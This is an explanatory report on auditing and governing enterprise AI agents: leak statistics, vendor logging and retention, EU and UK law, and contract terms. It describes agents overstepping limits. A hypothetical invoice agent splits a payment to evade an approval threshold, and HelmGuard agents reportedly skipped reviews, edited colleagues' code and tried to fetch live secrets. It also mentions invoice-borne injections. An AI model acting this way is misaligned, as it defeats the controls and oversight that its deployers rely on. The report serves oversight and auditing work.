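Software can record what people do, so researchers do not have to rely on survey respondents' memories. Eshed's *AI Is Now the #1 Data Exfiltration Vector in the Enterprise* used browser data from LayerX's business customers and found that 40% of files uploaded to generative AI tools contained personal or payment-card data. The data cover only companies that had bought LayerX's monitoring, and a browser monitor would miss an agent that runs outside the browser.

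Counts of incidents can include survey results. *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident register, is about the SailPoint survey of 353 people. A researcher counting the register's entries would count that survey as one incident.

### Passwords in public code

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counts leaks directly by scanning public commits (saved sets of changes to a project's files) on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets, meaning passwords, access keys and similar credentials, in the public commits of 2025, 34% more than in 2024. A secret appeared in 3.2% of commits made with the coding agent Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

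This comparison is less open to detection bias than a survey, because the same software scans both groups and GitGuardian knows how many commits it scanned. Deciding which commits belong in which group is difficult. GitGuardian classifies a commit as AI-assisted if a known AI bot account made it, or if its description has a "Co-Authored-By" line with an AI tool's email address. The Claude Code figures rely on that line. If a developer deletes it, or pastes in code from a chatbot, the commit looks like human work.

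GitGuardian describes the comparison group both as all public commits and as "human-only" commits. The choice hardly affects the result, since Claude Code accounted for only 0.4% of commits and excluding its commits would lower the average from 1.5% to 1.49%. Unmarked AI code in the "human" group matters more, because if it leaks more often than human code, the true difference is larger than the measured one.

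The 3.2% average for the year, or 32 per 1,000 commits, doesn't fit GitGuardian's own monthly figures, in which Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August. By December the rate had fallen to 13, about the same as the human rate. December accounted for more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits, so even if every other month had matched August, the average would have been about 26 per 1,000. That is twice the human rate, so "twice as often" looks like an upper limit for the year.

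The earlier difference in leak rates doesn't prove that the AI was careless either. From April, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as others. If every line has the same small chance of containing a password, a commit twice as long will leak about twice as often, whoever wrote it. One passage of GitGuardian's report says that commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year, when the leak rates also met, but another says that Claude Code's commits remained larger. GitGuardian connects the fall in leaks with the release of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Leak rates per 1,000 lines would help show whether commit size or the new model better explains the fall. If using an agent leads people to make larger commits, the agent may still be part of the cause, but scanning or splitting up large commits might help more than a better model.

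The people using the agent may differ too. GitGuardian reports on its website that 54% of active developers on GitHub made their first public commit in 2025. Suppose newcomers leak a secret in 4% of their commits and experienced developers in 1%, with or without AI. If newcomers write 70% of the AI-assisted commits and 20% of the others, secrets will leak in 3.1% of the AI-assisted commits and 1.6% of the others, even though the AI has no effect.

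A fairer comparison would use commits of similar size by the same developers on the same projects. An experiment that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without an agent would be better still. GitGuardian stresses that developers decide what to commit and can ignore an agent's warnings. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) nevertheless states that AI coding tools "doubled the rate" of leaks.

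### Agents that staff adopt without approval

Some agents appear in neither a company's inventory nor its count of agent incidents. Suppose Keller, the finance clerk, installs an agent on a laptop and lets it answer suppliers' emails through Keller's own account. The company's inventory lists only agents it has bought or connected to its gateway, so it omits this one. If the agent sends the photographer's account number to marketing, the mail server records an email from Keller. If anyone notices the leak, the company will probably put it down to human error, and Keller has a good reason not to correct the mistake.

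TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, an opinion piece, explains that agents like OpenClaw, which is open source and can be installed by anyone, read email and open files with the user's own permissions. It also cites a report by the security company UpGuard in which nearly 90% of security professionals, the group that usually answers surveys about company controls, used unapproved AI tools themselves.

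Surveying employees gives a better idea of how common unapproved AI use is, since they may admit to things they wouldn't tell their employer. In November 2025, Sapio surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US for BlackFog, and 49% said they used AI tools at work that their employer had not sanctioned. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* reports a survey of 1,005 American workers by Zapier, which sells automation software. In it, 26% said they had used a personal device or account to reach AI tools that their organisation restricted. Both surveys cover AI tools in general, so neither shows how many unapproved agents are in use.

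Approved tools may feature in 77% of the exposures in BlackFog's survey of security staff because staff miss more of the leaks through unapproved tools. If both kinds of tool leaked data equally often, but staff detected 80% of the leaks through approved tools and 20% of the rest, approved tools would account for 80% of the detected leaks. Approved tools probably also get more use, so the 77% doesn't show that they are more dangerous.

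Leaving out unapproved agents can also make a company's violation rate look too low. If approved agents commit 200 violations in 100,000 runs, the company will calculate a rate of 0.2%. But if unapproved agents commit another 200 in 20,000 runs, the true rate is 0.33%, and the company has missed half the violations. Network logs may show some of these agents connecting to model providers, but not those running on an employee's own device and internet connection.

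### Measuring a real rate

A company needs random audits of complete traces to find out how often its agents break rules. Company A and company B would then get similar results, because the quality of their everyday monitoring would no longer affect them. If the accounts-payable company audited 1,500 runs and found three violations, it would estimate a violation rate of 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 0.6%.

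The company would have to publish the number of runs it audited as well as the number of violations. Readers would also need the definition of a violation, the mix of tasks, the share of actions missing from the traces, and the share of planted violations that the reviewers caught.

If publication is voluntary, companies with bad results may withhold them. A regulator or trade body could avoid this by choosing the companies at random too, as DSIT does for its survey, and requiring them to take part. The resulting rate would still cover only the agents the companies know about, so it would leave out Keller's agent until somebody found the program on the laptop.

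## What a company that did not build the model can see, demand and must do

A company that runs its own harness and rents only the model can record every prompt, tool call and result itself, which gives it complete traces to audit. When a company buys a finished agent, the vendor runs the harness and decides which records the company gets.

### What three vendors hand over

The business versions of Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude all come with logs. The table shows what the vendors promised on their own pages as of December 2026, unless an entry gives another date.

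| Product | Contents of the records | How the customer gets them | How far back they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompts, responses, references to files and their sensitivity labels | Search, export or Microsoft's security software | 180 days by default |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Logs and metadata from the company's workspace | Unalterable log files, within minutes (December 2025) | Chats until the user deletes them, or a limit of at least 90 days that the company sets |
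| Claude Enterprise | Prompts, responses, uploaded files and the content of tool calls | A compliance interface, on request | 180 days for the exported audit log, which has no chat text |

Copilot's audit records would help in the photographer's case. According to Microsoft, each one lists the user, the time, where the interaction took place and references to the files that Copilot opened. Microsoft also captures the prompt, the response and any sensitivity label on the files. A reviewer could trace the account number from the reply back to the supplier's record. But the log holds only a reference to the supplier's record, so if a colleague corrects that record the next day, the reviewer may open the corrected version and wrongly conclude that the agent invented the old number.

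The text of a conversation can be harder to get than a record that it took place. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft promises only that its data-security software "attempts to retrieve the chat text" for each event. A separate Microsoft interface exports prompts and responses. Microsoft says its security product Defender receives the events only if the customer has turned on a connector. Faults can also leave the log incomplete. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reported that in August 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault that had caused the log to omit files Copilot had opened. A company can check for such gaps by asking the agent about a known file and then looking for that file in the log.

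Claude has two sets of records, which a buyer could easily confuse. The audit log that Anthropic lets customers export identifies chats by number, without titles or text, so the company could see from it that Keller used Claude one morning but not what Keller asked. The text is available through the Compliance API, which the customer's software can use to fetch records. For Cowork and Claude Code, Anthropic's agents for office work and programming, Anthropic lists prompts, responses and the content of tool calls as available. These records are close to a full trace and would probably be enough to find both halves of the split payment.

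A company that only rents the model gets much less from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives customers of its developer console only a feed of events, such as logins and settings changes. This would matter little to the accounts-payable company if its own harness kept good traces. But if the company had never turned on content recording, Anthropic's feed would not supply the missing content.

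OpenAI's equivalent is the Compliance Platform, which lets Enterprise and Edu customers connect their records to legal-search, DLP and security software. According to the 11 December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), the platform exports log files that nobody can alter, with a delay of minutes. Being unalterable makes the files better evidence in a dispute, but the delay is too long to stop the photographer's leak, so a feed like this supports only later review.

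The data that vendors record changes quickly. One version of Anthropic's help article marks the content of Cowork and Claude Code sessions as a beta feature. Another version drops that label and adds Claude's add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. OpenAI's help page is dated only "23 days ago", so someone reading a printout later can't tell how old the information is. A company should keep a dated copy of the pages it relied on when it chose the product.

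All these records describe what users and agents did. They may not show a fault in the vendor's own software, and the customer can't see the vendor's internal logs. Such a fault may be visible only through its effects, as when Copilot summarised labelled emails. The customer therefore still needs planted messages and marked files, even with good logs.

### How long the records last

Microsoft says Copilot's audit logs last 180 days by default, depending on the customer's licence and settings. If the accounts-payable company relied on logs with that limit and audited its agent once a year, 185 days of records would be gone by the day of the audit. At two violations a day, the missing records would have covered about 370 violations.

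By default, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them. An employee who has used an agent to break a rule can therefore delete the conversation, and the company would then depend on whatever it had already exported. Enterprise customers can instead set a fixed limit of 90 days or more.

Regular export to the company's own storage solves both problems, and storage is cheap. Even if every run used 30,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, a year of traces would take about 44 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Protecting the extra copy is more of a burden than storing it.

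### Reasoning the customer cannot read

As Bolin's example showed, Codex receives only a readable summary of the model's reasoning. Microsoft and Anthropic say the records above contain prompts, responses, files and tool calls, but they don't mention reasoning. A reviewer therefore usually has to infer from an agent's actions why it broke a rule.

The trace of the split payment fits three explanations, which call for different repairs. The agent may have thought the €10,000 limit applied to each payment, taken the automatic reply as permission to go ahead, or understood the rule and split the invoice to get round it. Clearer wording would fix a misread limit, and a proper approval button would fix a misread reply. If the agent was evading the rule, the company should stop relying on instructions and enforce the limit in the payment tool.

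The company can narrow this down by changing one circumstance at a time. Suppose it gives the agent 50 test invoices of €14,800 with the approver at work and 50 with the approver away. The agent splits none in the first group and six in the second. If the approver's absence had no effect, all six would fall in the second group only about 1.3% of the time. The misreading of the limit looks less likely, because it should have caused splits in both groups. To separate the other two explanations, the company could then replace the automatic reply with an explicit refusal and see whether the agent still splits invoices.

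Developers can read more of a model's reasoning than their customers can, but they still report limits to what they can learn from it, as OpenAI did in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (2026).

A company can establish that the agent broke the rule without knowing its intent. Two payments, one invoice and no approval are enough evidence. Intent matters when the company decides what to repair and whether the same fault is likely to appear elsewhere.

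### Notice that the model has changed

A violation rate measured on one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version. The accounts-payable company needs 30 days of clean audits to show that p is below 0.2%. If the model changes every three months, the company spends a third of its time without that evidence. If it changes every month, the next version arrives about when the audits are complete.

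How much warning a company gets before a model changes depends on what it has bought. Developers usually let customers who rent a model specify a dated version, and announce in advance when they will retire it. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. When a company buys a finished product, the vendor typically chooses the model and can replace it without the customer doing anything. Even a dated version can behave differently after the developer reconfigures its servers.

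An update can also change what the agent can do. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that access to a new data source, a new kind of action or less human oversight can alter the legal position even if the product's purpose stays the same. Its example is a retailer that is happy for an agent to check order status but wants to assess refunds separately. The equivalent in accounts payable would be an update that lets the agent edit supplier records as well as read them. The company's earlier tests would not have measured how often it edits them wrongly.

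### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out what a deployer must do. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act uses the word "provider" for the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer's main duties are to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor it on that basis
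- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they are under its control, for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system at work

If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of job applicants' files might count.

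The words "under its control" leave a gap for companies that buy finished agents, because the deployer has no duty to keep logs that the vendor holds. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, also for at least six months, but Article 26 does not entitle the deployer to read them. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs.

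The default limit of 180 days is also slightly too short. Six months last 181 to 184 days, so a deployer that had to keep such logs and left the default unchanged would fall one to four days short of the six-month minimum. A 90-day limit would cover only about half of the required period.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so Article 26 would normally apply to a hiring agent. It would not normally apply to the accounts-payable agent, because paying invoices is not on the list. An exception for narrow procedural tasks might cover an agent that only finds a free hour for an interview, but the exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

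Under Article 25, a company that didn't build its model can still legally become the provider if it takes a general-purpose system that is not high-risk and uses it for a purpose that makes it high-risk. It then has a provider's heavier duties, such as technical documentation and risk management. This could happen without anyone deciding to build an AI system, for example if a personnel department asks an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants.

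None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Limits on recording staff and customers

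Data-protection law already applies to both agents, and it covers the company's monitoring as well as any leaks. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a company needs a legal basis for recording personal data. The company may collect only the data its purpose requires, may keep it only as long as necessary, and must tell people what it is doing with their data. The photographer's account number is personal data because the photographer is a person. The cleaning firm's account number usually isn't personal data, but the name of the clerk who asked about it is.

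Courts have also set limits on how employers read their staff's messages. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had monitored an employee's messaging account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life, partly because its courts had not established whether the employer had notified him of the monitoring beforehand. Employees' requests to an agent can be as revealing as their messages, for example when someone asks how much sick leave they have left.

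National employment law may add further requirements. In Germany, the works council, which represents the staff, has a say in the introduction of technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If a company uses AI to evaluate its employees from the agents' traces, that evaluation can be a high-risk use under Annex III. A monitor that ranks finance clerks by how often their agents break rules probably falls into this category, while one that flags an unapproved payment probably doesn't.

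A company can keep less data and still run its audits. The accounts-payable company could keep a short record of every run, listing the tools, recipients, amounts and approvals. It would keep the full text for longer than 30 days only if a monitor flagged the run or the run was in the random 5% sample. With 50 sampled runs and about 12 alarms a day, that would be roughly 6% of runs. Investigators who learn of a leak more than 30 days later would then usually find the recipient of the email but not the body. Article 26 allows data-protection law to override the six-month minimum, so a hiring company can't justify keeping everything just by citing that minimum.

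Privacy also gives companies a reason to monitor. The risks that Britain's Information Commission (ICO) has raised include agents using more personal information than they need or disclosing sensitive data to an unauthorised third party, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026). Without any record, the company cannot notice such a disclosure or tell the person affected.

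### Guidance and proposals

Most of the texts written specifically about agents are not binding.

| Text | Status by December 2026 | Does it cover the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Binding | Yes, for personal data |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not |
| Singapore's framework (January 2026) | Voluntary guidance | Yes |
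| UK cyber-security advice (August 2026) | Guidance | Yes |
| ICO's expectations (October 2026) | Consultation, with guidance to follow | Yes, for personal data |
| AI clause in the UK's cyber-security bill (October 2026) | Proposal | Perhaps, after certain incidents |

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess risks and limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, make people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and inform its users. It also says people should approve certain actions, such as those that are hard to reverse, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. For example, a clerk who has approved 200 correct payments in a row may approve the next one without reading it, and the log will still show a valid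 approval.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. According to DIGIT's summary, the NCSC distinguishes between agents whose actions a person approves in advance, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that run without human review. For riskier uses, it recommends human oversight, software-enforced limits, named people responsible for the agent, and real-time monitoring. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, notes that the NCSC also addresses small and medium-sized organisations. These organisations may find real-time monitoring the hardest part to follow, because someone has to be available to respond. In joint guidance described in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US warn that it may be harder to establish when and how an agent went wrong.

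The ICO ran a call for evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects companies to be able to identify when an agent is operating, and suggests that they register each agent with an owner, a set purpose and set permissions. In accounts payable, registration would settle who is responsible for a run that an incoming invoice started, and make it harder to enter the agent's payments under Keller's name. The ICO doubts that one general explanation at the start is enough when the sources and recipients of data can change with every run, and accepts that further notices may add "friction".

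These expectations interpret a law that already binds companies, so they carry more weight than ordinary advice, but they are not yet final. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) writes for the ICO that guidance will follow in spring 2027. His article concerns consumer products, but it stresses a duty to be able to demonstrate compliance continuously, which would be difficult for any company without traces.

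The UK government has also proposed a new power to investigate how AI-related cyber incidents happen. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it tabled the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that the bill updates rules for essential and digital services, which twelve regulators oversee. Most finance departments are outside those sectors.

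Critics disagree about whether the clause is too weak or too strong. Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that it applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but "you can't lose oversight you never had". He draws on experience at the company HelmGuard, where agents skipped required reviews and changed colleagues' code, typically 50 to 100 steps into a task. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it, so there was no incident to report. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause gives very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Both may be right, because a power can cover many companies but apply only in narrow circumstances.

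Such a power helps only if the records still exist when officials ask for them. A vendor's logs could be gone after 90 or 180 days unless the customer has exported them or the later rules require someone to preserve them. A broader AI law seems unlikely to settle this soon, because the government has not committed to a dedicated AI bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

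### Who should answer for a violation

Vendors can argue that only the deployer knows its rules. The developer of the accounts-payable agent's model can't know that marketing isn't allowed to have a photographer's bank details, since another company may allow it. The deployer also chose to let the agent open supplier records, write emails and make payments. Goel and Gurevych's experiments support the vendors' argument, since agents leaked far less when told to consider the recipient before writing, and any deployer can add such an instruction.

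Deployers can reply that they can't retrain the model, postpone every update or read the vendor's internal logs. The same experiments also support this reply, because leak rates on identical tasks differed greatly between models, and customers did not cause the difference. A customer can choose the model that leaks less, but only if someone has published a comparison of the current versions.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By this test, the deployer should bear the cost of the split payment, because a simple check in its payment tool would have stopped it. Microsoft should bear the cost of the Copilot fault, because customers could not fix it. The developer and the deployer should share the cost of an attack through a line planted in an invoice, because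 the developer can train the model to resist such text and the deployer can prevent an agent that reads outside emails from sending out the whole supplier list.

This division doesn't work if the injured party can't prove what happened. Suppose an update triples the violation rate, and the company blames the developer. The developer can answer that the company's invoices or instructions changed at the same time. To test that answer, the company needs the date of the update and the earlier version, and the developer has both. It would therefore be fair to expect whichever side holds the records to produce them, and to hold it against that side if it doesn't.

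Regulators tend to turn first to the company that deployed the agent. Legal 500 reports that the Financial Conduct Authority has stated that regulated firms remain responsible for their obligations when they rely on a third party. A bank whose agent leaks customers' details has to answer to the regulator first and can then try to recover its losses from the vendor, though how much it can recover depends largely on the contract.

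### Contract terms that narrow the gap

Log export is the most useful contract term for most companies, because the others are hard to enforce without records. The contract should name the fields to be exported, since "audit logs" alone could mean a list of chat identifiers. The fields should include the arguments of tool calls, the recipients and the version of the model that answered. The contract should also set a maximum delay and guarantee access for some time after it ends.

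Notice of updates is much more useful if the customer can try the new version before switching. Legal 500 recommends a contract that fixes the scope of the first deployment and includes a way to assess and approve changes. For example, the accounts-payable company could run the new version on 1,500 representative invoices in a test system and postpone the switch if it finds seven or more violations. This rule would wrongly postpone about 3% of updates that leave the violation rate at 0.2% and catch about 79% of those that triple it. Without a trial period, the first evidence would come from real payments. Vendors can fairly object to long delays because some updates repair security faults, so the contract might let those through immediately, with notice on the same day.

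The GDPR already requires a vendor that processes personal data for a company to report a personal data breach to that company without undue delay. The company then generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the vendor may not consider a fault to be a breach, as Microsoft's defence of the Copilot fault suggests. Microsoft's advisory also came 13 days after customers first reported the fault. A useful incident-notice clause would therefore cover the failure of any control the customer has configured, whether or not an outsider saw the data, and require the vendor to give the date the fault began.

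Testing rights let a company look for faults that the vendor hasn't noticed or hasn't disclosed. A vendor's standard terms may forbid the kind of inspection that exposed Grok Build's uploads, so the contract should permit such inspection, planted injections and repeated runs on the company's own machines and in a test account. The vendor can reasonably exclude tests that might affect other customers. The GDPR also entitles a company to information and audits from a vendor that processes personal data on its behalf, but in practice a large vendor may offer an auditor's certificate instead, which would not have revealed a split payment.

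A small company may be unable to change a large vendor's terms, but it can compare vendors' published terms before it buys and give the agent fewer permissions where the records are poor. For instance, if a vendor won't export the arguments of tool calls, the accounts-payable company could let that agent prepare payments but not release them. The company's own payment system, which keeps a log the company controls, would release them after a clerk's approval.
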